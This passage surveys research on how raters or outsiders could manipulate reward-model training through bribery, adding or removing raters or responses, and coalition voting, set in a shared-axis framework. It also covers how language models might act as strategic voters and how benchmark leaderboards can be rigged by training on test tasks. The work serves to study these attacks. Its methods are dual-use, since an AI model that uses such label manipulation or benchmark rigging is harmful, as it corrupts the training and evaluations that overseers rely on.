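Bribery can also become harder when the outsider has fewer options. Brandt and colleagues consider an outsider who avoids attention by never moving the target, p, to first place on a bribed ballot. Suppose the axis is a, p, c and four raters with weights 7, 5, 4 and 2 all put a first. An outsider who could put p first would only need to bribe the heaviest raters. Without that option, the outsider can only move raters from a to c, and p at least ties with both rivals only if the raters who put a first and those who put c first each have a total weight of 9. Finding such an equal split is again the Partition problem, and the weighted version of this bribery problem is NP-complete.

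Adding or removing raters is computationally easy under the rule that elects only Condorcet winners, and under rules such as Llull and Kemeny. To help p in the example with 101 raters, the outsider removes raters from the left group or adds raters whose peaks are at p or to its right. Either method takes 19 raters to bring p to a tie, whereas ten bribes make p win outright, because moving a rater from one side to the other changes the margin by two.

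An outsider might also split the raters into two groups that each shortlist responses for a final vote by everyone. A hundred raters can be split in about 10^30 ways. On an axis, the outsider only has to choose how many raters with each peak go into each group. With five responses and 20 raters at each peak, that leaves about four million cases. For longer lists, Brandt and colleagues' algorithm tries every possible leftmost and rightmost winner in each group. These four responses divide the axis into at most nine regions, and the algorithm only has to check how many raters from each region join each group. The problem is therefore in P for Llull, although it is NP-complete without an axis.

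### Adding raters under approval voting

In approval voting, each rater marks every response as acceptable or not, and the response with the most approvals wins. If raters share an axis, the responses each rater approves form an unbroken stretch of it.

Suppose a developer wants c to win in the painkiller example and can add a few raters from a reserve list. Only raters who approve c are worth adding, but it isn't obvious which. A rater who approves b and c helps c against d, while one who approves c and d helps c against b. Without an axis, raters can approve any combination of responses, and choosing the best raters to add is NP-hard. Faliszewski and colleagues found a greedy method that solves the problem when there is an axis. When a tie counts as success, the method works as follows.

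1. Start at the target and move right to the nearest response with more approvals than the target.
2. Only raters whose approvals stop before this rival can help the target catch up. Among them, add those whose approvals extend least far to the left, since they help the fewest rivals on that side. Add just enough to bring the target level.
3. Update the totals and repeat for the next rival on the right that is still ahead.
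4. Do the same on the left, with the two directions exchanged. If the method runs out of suitable raters or exceeds the limit on additions, the target cannot win.

A response between the target and the rival cannot end up with more approvals than the target, because it starts with no more and every added rater who approves it also approves the target.

For example, suppose the reserve list has one rater who approves only c, two who approve b and c, and two who approve c and d.

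| Approvals | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current raters | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| After adding one rater who approves only c, and one who approves b and c | 4 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| After adding one who approves c and d | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Response d is the first rival to the right, and c needs two more approvals to catch it. The method first adds the rater who approves only c, then one who approves both b and c. To catch e, it then adds a rater who approves c and d, which brings c level with all its rivals after three additions. If the developer had started by adding both raters who approve b and c, b would have risen to 9 approvals, and c would have needed a fourth rater to catch it.

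A similar method finds the best raters to remove. Brandt and colleagues adapted the idea to bribery, but start from the far end of the axis. They find the furthest rival that would still beat the target. Among raters who approve that rival but not the target, they bribe those whose approvals extend furthest back towards the target. The target already beats the rivals beyond that one, so it doesn't matter how far a rater's approvals extend in their direction. Without an axis, approval bribery is NP-complete.

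### Adding and removing responses

The choice of responses can also decide the winner. In an earlier example, adding two paraphrases of c made c win the Borda count, even though every ballot still fitted a shared axis.

The complexity results here concern plurality. Without a shared axis, adding a response can reduce the first-place totals of all the others, and choosing which responses to add or remove is NP-hard. With a shared axis, a response's first-place total depends only on which remaining responses are nearest to it on each side. If the developer removes d from the painkiller list, the raters who put it first switch to c or e, and nobody else's first choice changes.

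Faliszewski and colleagues used the shared axis to find polynomial-time algorithms. To add responses that help a target, their algorithm tries each pair of neighbours the target could have, which fixes the target's score. For each pair, it works along the axis on each side to find the fewest additions that keep every rival from passing that score. This works because an added response takes first places only from its neighbours.

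### Where selecting raters stays hard

Yang, in *On the Complexity of Borda Control in Single-Peaked Elections*, proved that adding or removing voters to make a candidate win under the Borda rule is NP-hard even on one axis. Reward-model training on all labels roughly follows the Borda rule, so this result most closely matches the case of a developer who selects raters to favour a response. Unlike the known hardness for coalitions on an axis, this hardness doesn't come from large weights, because every voter counts equally.

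The hardness result requires a long list of responses. When the number of responses is fixed, the developer only has to decide how many raters with each ballot to add or remove, a problem in P. A developer who doesn't need the smallest possible change could also drop the raters who rank the target lowest and see whether that is enough.

Yang also proved that these problems are in P when preferences are single-dived, meaning each rater has a least favourite point on the axis and likes responses more the further they are from it. This would describe raters who accept either a clear refusal or a complete answer but dislike anything in between.

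Some forms of bribery are computationally easy under Borda. In *swap bribery*, the outsider pays for each swap of two neighbouring responses on a ballot, which means paying for each reversed pairwise label. In *shift bribery*, the outsider pays only to move the target response up. Elkind and colleagues report polynomial-time algorithms for bribery problems of this kind when opinions share an axis, under several rules including plurality, Borda and rules that elect the Condorcet winner.

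The easy results for majority-based rules can also depend on the ballots fitting the axis exactly. Yang and Guo showed in *Controlling Elections with Bounded Single-Peaked Width* that controlling a Copeland election by adding or removing voters becomes NP-hard again when ballots fit the axis only after some neighbouring candidates are merged into pairs. This holds for versions of Copeland that give less than a full point for a tie.

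The table summarises the main results for outsiders.

| Rule and attack | No shared axis | Shared axis |
|---|---|---|
| Approval: bribery | NP-complete | P |
| Approval: adding or removing raters | NP-hard | P |
| Llull: bribery, with weights or prices but not both | NP-complete | P |
| Llull: bribery with weights and prices | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Llull: splitting raters into two groups | NP-complete | P |
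| Kemeny: bribery, with weights or prices but not both | NP-hard | P |
| Kemeny: bribery with weights and prices | NP-hard | NP-complete |
| Plurality: adding or removing responses | NP-hard | P |
| Borda: adding or removing raters | NP-hard | NP-hard |

### Can an axis make an easy problem hard?

A shared axis does not make control computationally harder. The outsider chooses among raters and responses whose ballots are already fixed, so the axis removes none of the outsider's options. Brandt and colleagues note that any algorithm for the general problem therefore still works. An axis can make manipulation harder, because manipulators write their own ballots and it can rule out the ones that would have made their task easy.

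Faliszewski and colleagues designed their artificial rule to work this way. Voters submit approval ballots, and the rule treats the name of the alphabetically first candidate as a logical formula. With three or more candidates, it works as follows:

- If the ballots fit no axis, every candidate wins.
- If the ballots fit an axis, every candidate wins provided that the formula is satisfiable and at least one ballot approves nobody. Otherwise, nobody wins.

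A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true or false to its variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is a standard NP-complete problem.

Without the restriction to an axis, three manipulators can always succeed if one approves the first and second candidates, another the second and third, and the last the first and third. No axis can place all three pairs side by side, so every candidate wins. When ballots must fit an axis, the manipulators cannot cast these three together. One manipulator can submit an empty ballot if no honest voter has, but the group still needs to know whether the formula is satisfiable, so their problem is NP-complete.

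The example proves that an axis can raise complexity, but part of the difficulty comes from the rule. When the ballots fit an axis, even an honest official may have to decide whether the formula is satisfiable before announcing the result. The rule therefore fails Bartholdi and colleagues' requirement that a voting method be easy to use. Faliszewski and colleagues called their rule highly unnatural and conjectured that an axis would not raise complexity under any existing, natural rule, but it does under Menon and Larson's elimination rule when ballots are short.

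## How close to one axis are real raters, and what do exceptions change?

A shared axis makes many manipulation problems easy, but the proofs assume that every ballot fits it. Real raters make mistakes and care about several things at once, so there will nearly always be some ballots that don't fit. Nobody appears to have tested reward-model data for single-peakedness, and the best-known public datasets could not support such a test. Evidence from other kinds of rating suggests that one axis accounts for much, but not all, of people's disagreement. In theory, a single exception can turn an easy problem into an NP-complete one.

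### Testing whether rankings fit an axis

When raters submit complete rankings, a computer can find a shared axis, or prove that none exists, in time proportional to the total length of the ballots (Fitzsimmons and Lackner, *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*). One method builds the axis from the outside in, because any response that a rater ranks last must be at one end of the axis.

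1. List the responses that come last on at least one ballot. If there are three or more, no axis fits. Otherwise, put them at the ends.
2. Ignore the responses already placed and list those that now come last. Again there can be at most two, and they go just inside the ones already placed.
3. To choose a side for a response y, look at the placed response r that would be its neighbour. If some rater ranks y below both r and another unplaced response, y can't go next to r, because it would lie between two responses that the rater prefers to it.
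4. Repeat until every response has a place, then check all the ballots against the finished axis.

In the painkiller example with honest ballots, a and e each come last on some ballot, so they go at the ends of the axis. Among b, c and d, only b ever comes last. Rater 2 ranks b below both c and e, so b can't go between them and has to go next to a. c and d can then go in either order, so the ballots fit both a, b, c, d, e and a, b, d, c, e.

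Rankings that fit a single axis are stronger evidence of a shared axis when raters rank more responses. If ten raters ranked three responses at random, their rankings would fit some axis about 5 percent of the time. With five responses, the chance is below one in nine million.

Fitzsimmons and Lackner ask whether each rater's labels could come from a complete ranking that fits a common axis. This test is weaker when raters label only a few pairs, as most do. A rater who labels one pair fits any axis, because the response they picked could be their peak. Two labels can rule out some axes. If a rater prefers both x and z to y, their labels don't fit any axis that places y between x and z.

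Scattered labels also make the test harder to compute. Fitzsimmons and Lackner proved that it is NP-complete for such labels, even if one rater supplies a complete ranking. The method above starts from each rater's last place, which can't be read from scattered labels. The test can be done in polynomial time for rankings with ties, and also for scattered labels if someone proposes the axis in advance, for example from cautious to permissive. The computer then tries to fill in each rater's ranking from the bottom. At each step it takes a response from either end of the remaining axis and ranks it below the other remaining responses, provided the rater hasn't labelled it better than any of them. If neither end qualifies, the labels don't fit the axis. On the painkiller axis, a rater who prefers a to b and e to d fails at the first step, because the first label implies that the rater's peak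 is a and the second implies that it is e.

### What the public preference datasets can show

PRISM, a dataset of judgments from 1,500 people, and Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels both have only one rater per prompt. A single rater's ranking always fits some axis, so neither dataset can show whether raters share an axis.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more promising dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in five countries, and at least ten raters judged each of 2,582 prompts. But each rater only picked a favourite from four responses. Any of the four can be the peak on any axis, so these choices fit every axis. Testing for a shared axis would require several raters to rank the same responses in full.

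Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. For each prompt, participants chose among a balanced response, two responses at opposite poles of a value dimension, and a language model's default response. The analysis covered two dimensions, traditional versus secular values and security versus self-expression. Most people's average choices were near the balanced position on both dimensions, but in every country a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of poles.

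This shows that people's values differ in at least two ways, but each prompt could still have a shared axis. The written responses to any one prompt varied along only one of the dimensions, and single-peakedness only requires the responses being compared to lie on a line. The survey also recorded only first choices, so we can't tell whether people who chose one pole would have ranked the balanced response second.

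How closely raters fit one axis may depend on how the developer produces the responses they rate. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 language models mostly gave secular, self-expressive answers, so an ordinary sample of four responses often left out other values. For their Community Alignment dataset, they told a model to write responses that represent diverse values. This brings out more disagreement, but responses that differ in several respects at once seem less likely to fit one axis.

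*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) estimates how 2,387 Community Alignment raters weigh 15 features of a response. The raters disagreed about which features are good, whereas participants in studies of kidney allocation and food donation mostly disagreed about how much each feature matters. Wojtowicz and colleagues chose the number 15 for convenience and don't claim that 15 features are enough, so it doesn't measure how many dimensions raters have.

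### Community Notes and a second axis

The largest test of a one-dimensional model comes from fact-checking. On the social network X, users write and rate Community Notes, which add corrections to misleading posts. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. To work out who usually disagrees, its system gives each rater and each note a position on a line and predicts each rating as

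average + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position).

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted this model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each rater and note a second coordinate. To test whether the extra axis was real, they used a later, smaller release of the data to compare how well models with different numbers of axes predicted ratings held back from training. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

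| Number of axes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (root mean square) | 0.377 | 0.309 | 0.290 | 0.289 |

The first axis accounts for 78 percent of the total improvement in predictions, the second for nearly all the rest, and the third for almost nothing. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies. When they shuffled the ratings at random, a second axis no longer improved predictions. When they fitted raters' positions without notes about Covid or Ukraine and then predicted the ratings of those notes, the second axis helped more than the first.

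One axis of disagreement is also not the same as single-peaked preferences. Suppose three notes have positions −1, 0 and 1 and general helpfulness 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. Leaving out the terms that are the same for all three notes, the model predicts these scores:

| | Note at −1 | Note at 0 | Note at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater at −1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | **−0.5** |
| Rater at 0.1 | 0.4 | **0.2** | 0.6 |
| Rater at 1 | **−0.5** | 0.2 | 1.5 |

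The middle note is poor, and the moderate rater ranks it last, while each of the other two raters still prefers it to the note from the opposite side. Each note therefore comes last for one rater, so no axis fits the three rankings, even though the model has only one dimension. Responses to a prompt also differ in both quality and position, so a muddled compromise could likewise lead a reward model's raters to give rankings that fit no axis.

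### Majority cycles, elections and noise

In this example, majorities agree with the moderate rater on every pair, so there is no cycle. The absence of cycles therefore doesn't prove that raters share an axis, although a majority cycle among complete ballots would prove that they don't. Finding a Condorcet winner doesn't rule out cycles, because the other responses may form one, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out.

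Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, studied a related problem: how badly a single score per item fits the pooled preferences that a reward model can represent with its features. They used joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot answers. The fit got worse as they gave the model more detailed features. A model with coarse features treats some different items as identical, which hides disagreements that no set of scores could fit.

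This misfit can occur without any cycles. If 60 percent of raters prefer x to y, 60 percent prefer y to z and 60 percent prefer x to z, the majority ranking is x, y, z. But Bradley–Terry scores that match the first two figures predict 69 percent for the third. The results show that pooled preferences often don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, but many groups that share an axis wouldn't follow it either.

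Political elections are the standard example of a shared axis. In *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011) cite studies of US elections with few candidates, which found that most voters fit the left–right spectrum. But with three candidates, two thirds of all possible rankings fit any given axis, so most voters would fit even if they ranked the candidates at random. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite research on legislatures suggesting that votes can look one-dimensional when parties are strongly polarised, even if members disagree about several separate issues.

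Some ballots will not fit the axis because of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response as before 68 percent of the time. This rose to 74 percent when they had first called one response much better and fell to 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

If slips are independent and equally likely on both occasions, 68 percent agreement implies that one label in five is a slip, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. At that rate, only 11 percent of raters would label ten pairs without a slip. Ten people are a small sample, and not every slip makes a ballot inconsistent with the axis. Still, a developer with labels this noisy would struggle to tell a rater with unusual views from a careless one.

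### What one maverick changes

Faliszewski and colleagues call a voter whose ballot doesn't fit the axis a *maverick*. They proved that, with three responses and one maverick, weighted coalition manipulation is NP-complete for every scoring rule that gives second place more points than last. The Borda rule is one of these, and the same problem is in P for Borda when every ballot fits the axis.

Suppose the axis is a, p, b and a coalition with weights 7, 5, 4 and 2 wants p to win. One honest rater, of weight 18, is a maverick who submits a, b, p. Another, of weight 9, submits b, p, a. Under the Borda rule, these two raters give a and b 36 points each and p 9. If the whole coalition puts p first, p reaches 45, so a and b can each gain at most 9 without overtaking p. The coalition's second places are worth 18 points in total, so it must again split its weight evenly between a and b.

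Without the maverick, a and b could not both be ahead of p, because every ballot that fits the axis a, p, b gives p at least a third of its points, while the maverick gives p none. But this honest rater is an exception only to that axis. Both honest ballots fit the axis a, b, p. If the developer enforced that axis instead, every manipulator would have to submit the ballot p, b, a, and b would win.

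The maverick in this proof also needs a lot of weight. Both rivals, a and b, can be ahead of p only if twice p's score minus the scores of a and b is negative. For each unit of weight, a rater who puts p first adds 3 to this figure, a rater who puts p second adds nothing, and a maverick who puts p last subtracts 3. The mavericks must therefore outweigh the honest raters who put p first. If they don't, the manipulators can all cast the same ballot, as they could without mavericks. A few mavericks of ordinary weight therefore make the three-response problem hard only when very few honest raters put p first.

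### Veto and small departures by everyone

The veto rule, under which only last places matter, tolerates more exceptions. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that, with m responses, the weighted problem stays in P for up to m − 3 mavericks and is NP-complete if there can be more.

A ballot that fits the axis always ranks one of the two end responses last, so only mavericks can rank any of the m − 2 responses in between last. Each maverick ranks just one response last, so with m − 3 mavericks or fewer, at least one response is never ranked last and gets the maximum score. The target can then win only if it is never ranked last either, so the coalition only has to check whether any honest ballot ranks it last.

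One more maverick can remove this guarantee. Suppose the axis is a, p, c, d, b and three mavericks, each of weight 9, rank p, c and d last, respectively. A coalition with weights 7, 5, 4 and 2 can make p win only by giving a and b at least 9 last-place votes each, so it must again split its total weight of 18 equally between them.

| Rule | No mavericks | Up to one | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
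| Borda, three responses | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Veto, three responses | P | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Veto, four responses | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Veto, five responses | P | P | P | NP-complete |
| Veto, six responses | P | P | P | P |

All these results are for weighted raters. With equal weights and a short list, the problem stays easy, as it does without mavericks.

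Noisy raters may be better described as a group in which everyone is slightly off the axis. Faliszewski and colleagues consider raters whose ballots would fit the axis after swapping two neighbouring responses. With three responses, every ranking is at most one such swap from fitting, so the problem is as hard as it is with unrestricted rankings. Under veto, the problem is NP-complete for three or four responses but in P for five or more, because some response is then at least two places from both ends of the axis and still never comes last. The same thresholds apply if raters may put any response first, as long as the rest of their ranking fits.

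If raters dislike the middle of the axis most, instead of being single-peaked, the results for three responses reverse. Manipulation becomes NP-complete instead of easy under the Borda rule, and easy instead of NP-complete under a rule that gives 3, 1 and 0 points.

### Mavericks and outsiders

Someone who bribes or selects raters can often work around a few mavericks. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that, under approval voting, the problems of bribing, adding and removing raters stay in P if the number of mavericks grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size. To add or remove raters, that person can try every combination of mavericks, about a million if there are twenty, and use the single-peaked method for everyone else.

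A large pool of raters will probably have more mavericks than this allows. If 5 percent of 10,000 raters are mavericks, there are 500 of them, which gives far too many combinations to try. The theorem then no longer provides a fast method, but the outsider's problem isn't necessarily hard. It stays easy when the list of responses is short, since five responses allow only 32 different approval ballots.

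Under plurality, the problem of manipulating the result by adding or removing responses can also be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of mavericks. If the number of mavericks can grow as a fixed power of the input size, such as its square root, the problem is NP-complete.

### When manipulators may leave the axis

In the examples with mavericks so far, only honest raters submit ballots that don't fit the axis. If the developer accepts any ballot, manipulators can submit such ballots too, which can make a successful manipulation harder to compute while giving them more ways to succeed.

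For example, the earlier coalition with weights 7, 5, 4 and 2 faced the honest ballots x, y, p and y, x, p. It fails if its ballots must fit the axis x, y, p, but if they may leave the axis, it succeeds by splitting its weight evenly. A coalition with weights 8, 6, 2 and 2 has the same total but cannot split it evenly, so it fails either way.

When the axis is enforced, no coalition of this total weight can manipulate the result, so no computation is needed. If the axis is not enforced, whether a coalition can succeed depends on whether its weights can be split evenly, which is an NP-complete problem in general. Yet removing the restriction leaves no coalition worse off, because each can still cast every ballot it could cast before.

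A developer who accepts off-axis ballots to make manipulation NP-hard would therefore also allow more lies to work. A lone rater, such as rater 3 in the painkiller example, can use these extra lies without having to solve an NP-hard problem.

### Ties and short ballots

Whether raters who rank only their favourites count as exceptions depends on how fitting an axis is defined. The standard definition allows ties only between responses on opposite sides of the peak. A looser one lets raters treat all responses outside a stretch of the axis around their peak as equally bad. A rater who picks one favourite from four responses, as in Community Alignment, fits any axis under the looser definition but none under the standard one.

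Menon and Larson used the looser definition for their hardness result on round-down scoring. They also studied two other scoring methods. In one, unranked responses get the points for last place and ranked ones keep their usual points. The weighted problem is then in P for every scoring rule, because the manipulators can rank the target alone. In the other, unranked responses each get the average of the remaining points, and the problem with three responses is NP-complete for every scoring rule except plurality. Both results for three responses still hold with one maverick.

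Short ballots also affect majority-based rules. With three responses on an axis, manipulating the Copeland rule is in P when raters submit complete rankings. Menon and Larson proved that it becomes NP-complete with short ballots if each response in a tied pair earns less than a full point. Suppose the axis is a, p, b and there are three honest raters. One with weight 27 ranks only a, another with weight 27 ranks only b, and the third, with weight 9, ranks p first, then a, then b. A coalition of four raters with weights 7, 5, 4 and 2 wants p to win.

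If the whole coalition puts p first, p ties with both a and b, 27 to 27. But a still leads b by 36 to 27, and beating b would put a ahead of p, so the coalition must cancel a's lead of 9 exactly. It can do this if the members with weights 7 and 2 submit the ranking p, b, a and the other two rank only p. In general, finding members whose ballots produce the exact difference is NP-complete.

This extra hardness disappears under the standard definition, for which *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties* proved that allowing ties makes weighted manipulation no harder than with complete rankings, for scoring rules and Copeland. The same is true if raters may also have several neighbouring favourites.

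The looser definition also removes the guarantee that majority preferences won't cycle. Suppose nine raters share the axis x, y, z. Four rank only x, three rank y first, z second and x third, and two rank only z. Then x beats y 4 to 3, y beats z 3 to 2, and z beats x 5 to 4. If the six raters who ranked only one option had completed their rankings to fit the axis, y would have beaten x 5 to 4 and z 7 to 2.

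## Does hardness on paper protect a reward model in practice?

All the NP-hardness results so far, with or without a shared axis, are about worst cases. A rater who wants to manipulate a reward model faces one particular set of ballots, probably quite unlike those theorists construct for their proofs. Experiments suggest that quick methods usually find a successful lie if there is one. The rater's lack of information about the other labels and lack of control over them seem to be bigger obstacles than computational hardness.

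### How well quick methods do against the Borda rule

Davies and colleagues proved that manipulating the Borda rule is NP-hard for a coalition of two. They also tested how well quick methods find the smallest coalition that can make a chosen response win.

An older method, Reverse, fills in one ballot at a time, ranking the target first and then the rivals from lowest current score to highest. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that it never needs more than one manipulator above the minimum. A coalition with one member more than the minimum can therefore always find successful ballots quickly. The NP-hard part is deciding whether the coalition could succeed with one fewer member.

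Davies and colleagues' best method, Average Fit, first decides which point values each rival should get and only then writes the ballots. They proved that a fast procedure can always arrange the values into proper ballots if the coalition uses each value once per manipulator and gives each rival one value per manipulator. At each step, Average Fit divides each rival's remaining room for points by the number of values it has yet to receive, picks the rival with the highest result, and gives it the largest remaining value that fits.

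In the earlier example with responses p, x, y and z, two manipulators want p to win, and x, y and z can take 3, 2 and 1 more points without stopping p from winning. The manipulators must distribute the scores 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 among these three responses. Average Fit gives 2 and 1 to x, 2 and 0 to y, and 1 and 0 to z. The resulting ballots, p, y, x, z and p, x, z, y, make p win, whereas Reverse needs a third manipulator to do so.

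The tests used elections with 4 to 128 responses and 4 to 128 honest votes. In some, all rankings were equally likely. In others, each vote made the same ranking more likely in later votes, so that the second vote had an even chance of matching the first. The table shows how often each method found the smallest possible coalition. Largest Fit is a simpler version of Average Fit. It always gives the largest remaining value to the rival with the lowest score.

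| Honest votes | Elections | Reverse | Largest Fit | Average Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and uniform | 32,502 | 75% | 83% | 99% |
| Partly copied | 31,529 | 76% | 42% | over 99% |

Average Fit did nearly as well on long lists, with 98 percent at 128 responses, compared with 66 percent for Reverse. The table leaves out elections for which an exact solver could not find the optimum within an hour, but there were only 177 of these among the uniform elections and one among the others.

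These manipulators knew all the scores and could submit any ranking. The tests also didn't include single-peaked votes. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, included them in the experiments on the single transferable vote mentioned earlier and in similar ones on the veto rule, where almost every election was just as easy. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) concludes from such work that computational hardness is an ineffective barrier to manipulation in many settings.

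### How often a random lie works

Experiments cover only the rules and votes tested. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proves a result about all reasonable rules. It assumes that each of n voters ranks three options at random and independently, with all six rankings equally likely. Voter i then replaces the honest ballot with another random one. Let Mᵢ be the probability that this gives voter i a better outcome.

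The theorem excludes rules that are almost dictatorships and rules that almost never elect one of the options. To turn the rule into a dictatorship or a rule with only two possible winners, one must have to change its outcome for at least a fraction ε of all possible sets of ballots. For such a rule,

M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ ≥ C·ε⁶,

where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the rule or the number of voters. If the rule treats all options alike, the right side improves to C′·ε², with another constant C′. The average voter's chance of success with a random lie therefore shrinks no faster than 1/n.

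With three options, this has no bearing on computation, since a voter can try all six rankings. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) proves a version for four or more options and rules that treat all options alike. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removes the requirement of equal treatment. In these versions, the lie only has to reorder four neighbouring options on the honest ballot. With 60 options there are at most 1,368 such lies, so a voter who knows the other ballots can check them all.

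The guaranteed probabilities are extremely small. Mossel and Rácz's lower bound for n voters and k options is ε¹⁵/(10³⁹·n⁶⁷·k¹⁶⁶), or about 10⁻²³⁷ for ten voters, five options and ε = 0.1. They did not try to find the best bound, and the true probability may be far higher. Their theorem shows that opportunities to manipulate don't become exponentially rare as elections grow, but a developer can't use it to tell how common they are.

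Friedgut and colleagues themselves raise a more serious objection, that real votes are neither independent nor uniform. It is especially strong for raters who share an axis. Ten random rankings of five responses all fit a given axis only about twice in a billion draws, so single-peaked ballots contribute almost nothing to the probabilities in these theorems. The theorems would still hold even if no single-peaked group could manipulate the result, as is the case when everyone reports to the median rule. Friedgut and colleagues also point out that only a small minority of voters may have successful lies, while most voters may not be able to find any.

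### What a manipulator needs to know

Now suppose that rater 3 in the painkiller example doesn't know the other two ballots. Rater 3 knows only that they fit the axis, and considers all 16 single-peaked rankings equally likely for each. If a coin toss settles any tie, the false ballot c, b, a, d, e has the following effects across the 256 possible pairs of ballots:

- It gives rater 3 a better result in 35 cases.
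- It gives rater 3 a worse result in 29 cases.
- It changes nothing in 191 cases.
- In one case, it replaces d with a coin toss between rater 3's favourite, c, and least favourite, e.

The lie backfires mostly when the others lean towards caution, because it gives b an extra point and b then ties with or beats c. With so little information, rater 3 has hardly any reason to lie. But if rater 3 learns that both of the others like d or e best, 25 cases remain, and the lie improves the result in 23 of them. The other two are the coin toss and a case where nothing changes.

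Rater 3 only had to know which way the others lean. When raters share an axis, their leanings may be easy to guess from public opinion or a conversation with colleagues. A shared axis could therefore weaken the protection that comes from raters not knowing each other's views.

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (*Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, 2024) tested the value of partial information on a much larger scale. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks, of 26 sizes, to act as a single strategic voter under eight voting rules. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, which is closer to a group of raters judging one prompt than to a national election. Each network received its voter's utilities and one of six kinds of information about the electorate, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first or who would win under honest voting, and then chose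 a ranking to submit. The researchers measured the voter's gain over honest voting, as a share of the difference between that voter's best and worst outcomes, and compared it with the gain of an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot.

The Borda rule was highly manipulable. Even small networks learned to exploit it when they knew only which candidate a majority preferred in each pair. Instant-runoff voting resisted the networks well, although the ideal manipulator did better against it than against some other rules. Overall, the most resistant rules were maximin and Split Cycle, which discards the weakest majority in each cycle. Both elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. So does Copeland, the rule that majority labels approximate, but Holliday and colleagues did not test it.

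Nanson's rule is NP-hard for one voter to manipulate, but the networks manipulated it profitably in two of the three models of voters' preferences. In the third, the researchers placed voters and candidates at random on a plane, and voters preferred nearby candidates. This is a two-dimensional relative of single-peaked preferences. Gains from manipulation were lowest in this model, and even the best networks could not profitably manipulate Nanson, maximin or Split Cycle. The researchers did not test a one-dimensional version, so we can only guess that a single axis would have a similar effect.

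More candidates also made the networks' task harder. As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator's gains grew, but the networks achieved a smaller share of those gains. The method cannot go beyond six candidates because the network has one output for every possible ranking.

### Language models as strategic voters

A rater could also ask a language model for a good false ballot. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find one, using a benchmark of 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates, under plurality, Borda, approval, instant-runoff and Copeland. In exactly half of them, a false ballot can produce a better outcome under the model's assigned preferences. The model sees those preferences, the voting rule and the other four ballots. Depending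 on the version, the prompt asks for an honest vote, asks for the best achievable winner, stresses the civic value of honesty, or casts the model as an expert in voting theory.

The paper reports only the design of an experiment in which four models would produce 9,600 answers, along with some baselines that involve no language model. In elections where a profitable lie exists, a random valid ballot succeeds 22 percent of the time overall. The rate is 30 percent for instant-runoff, 27 percent for plurality, 22 percent for Copeland, 19 percent for approval and 13 percent for Borda.

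So a random ballot works best against instant-runoff and worst against Borda, whereas Borda was easy for Holliday and colleagues' networks to manipulate and instant-runoff was hard. The studies used different elections and different information, but a likely explanation is that successful lies under Borda are rarer and follow a simpler pattern. Under Borda, a voter can often succeed by ranking the main rival lower, while under instant-runoff the voter has to foresee the order of elimination.

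The language models' results, whatever they turn out to be, will be weak evidence about computational protection in small elections. The benchmark's scoring program finds the best lie by testing every possible ballot, and there are never more than 120. A rater with access to the other ballots could run the same search without a language model. The results would be more relevant when language models act as raters, because they would show whether a model lies without help or instruction.

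### Rigging a leaderboard

Benchmark leaderboards offer an example of an NP-hard manipulation problem with real data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats each task in a benchmark as a voter that ranks the competing AI models. A developer who trains a model on a task's test data moves the model up that task's ranking. The paper proves that choosing the set of tasks that brings the model to first place overall with the least effort, a form of shift bribery, is NP-hard under the Borda rule. It is also NP-hard under mean win rate, which averages the share of rivals a model beats on each task and gives the same order as Borda when there are no ties.

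They then used standard optimisation software to solve the problem exactly on two real leaderboards. The MMLU leaderboard covers 22 models and 57 subjects, so a developer has about 10¹⁷ sets of subjects to choose from. The BIG-Bench Hard leaderboard covers 4,507 models and 24 tasks. For each model, they computed the smallest number of subjects or tasks the developer would have to train on. The table gives the median across models.

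| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

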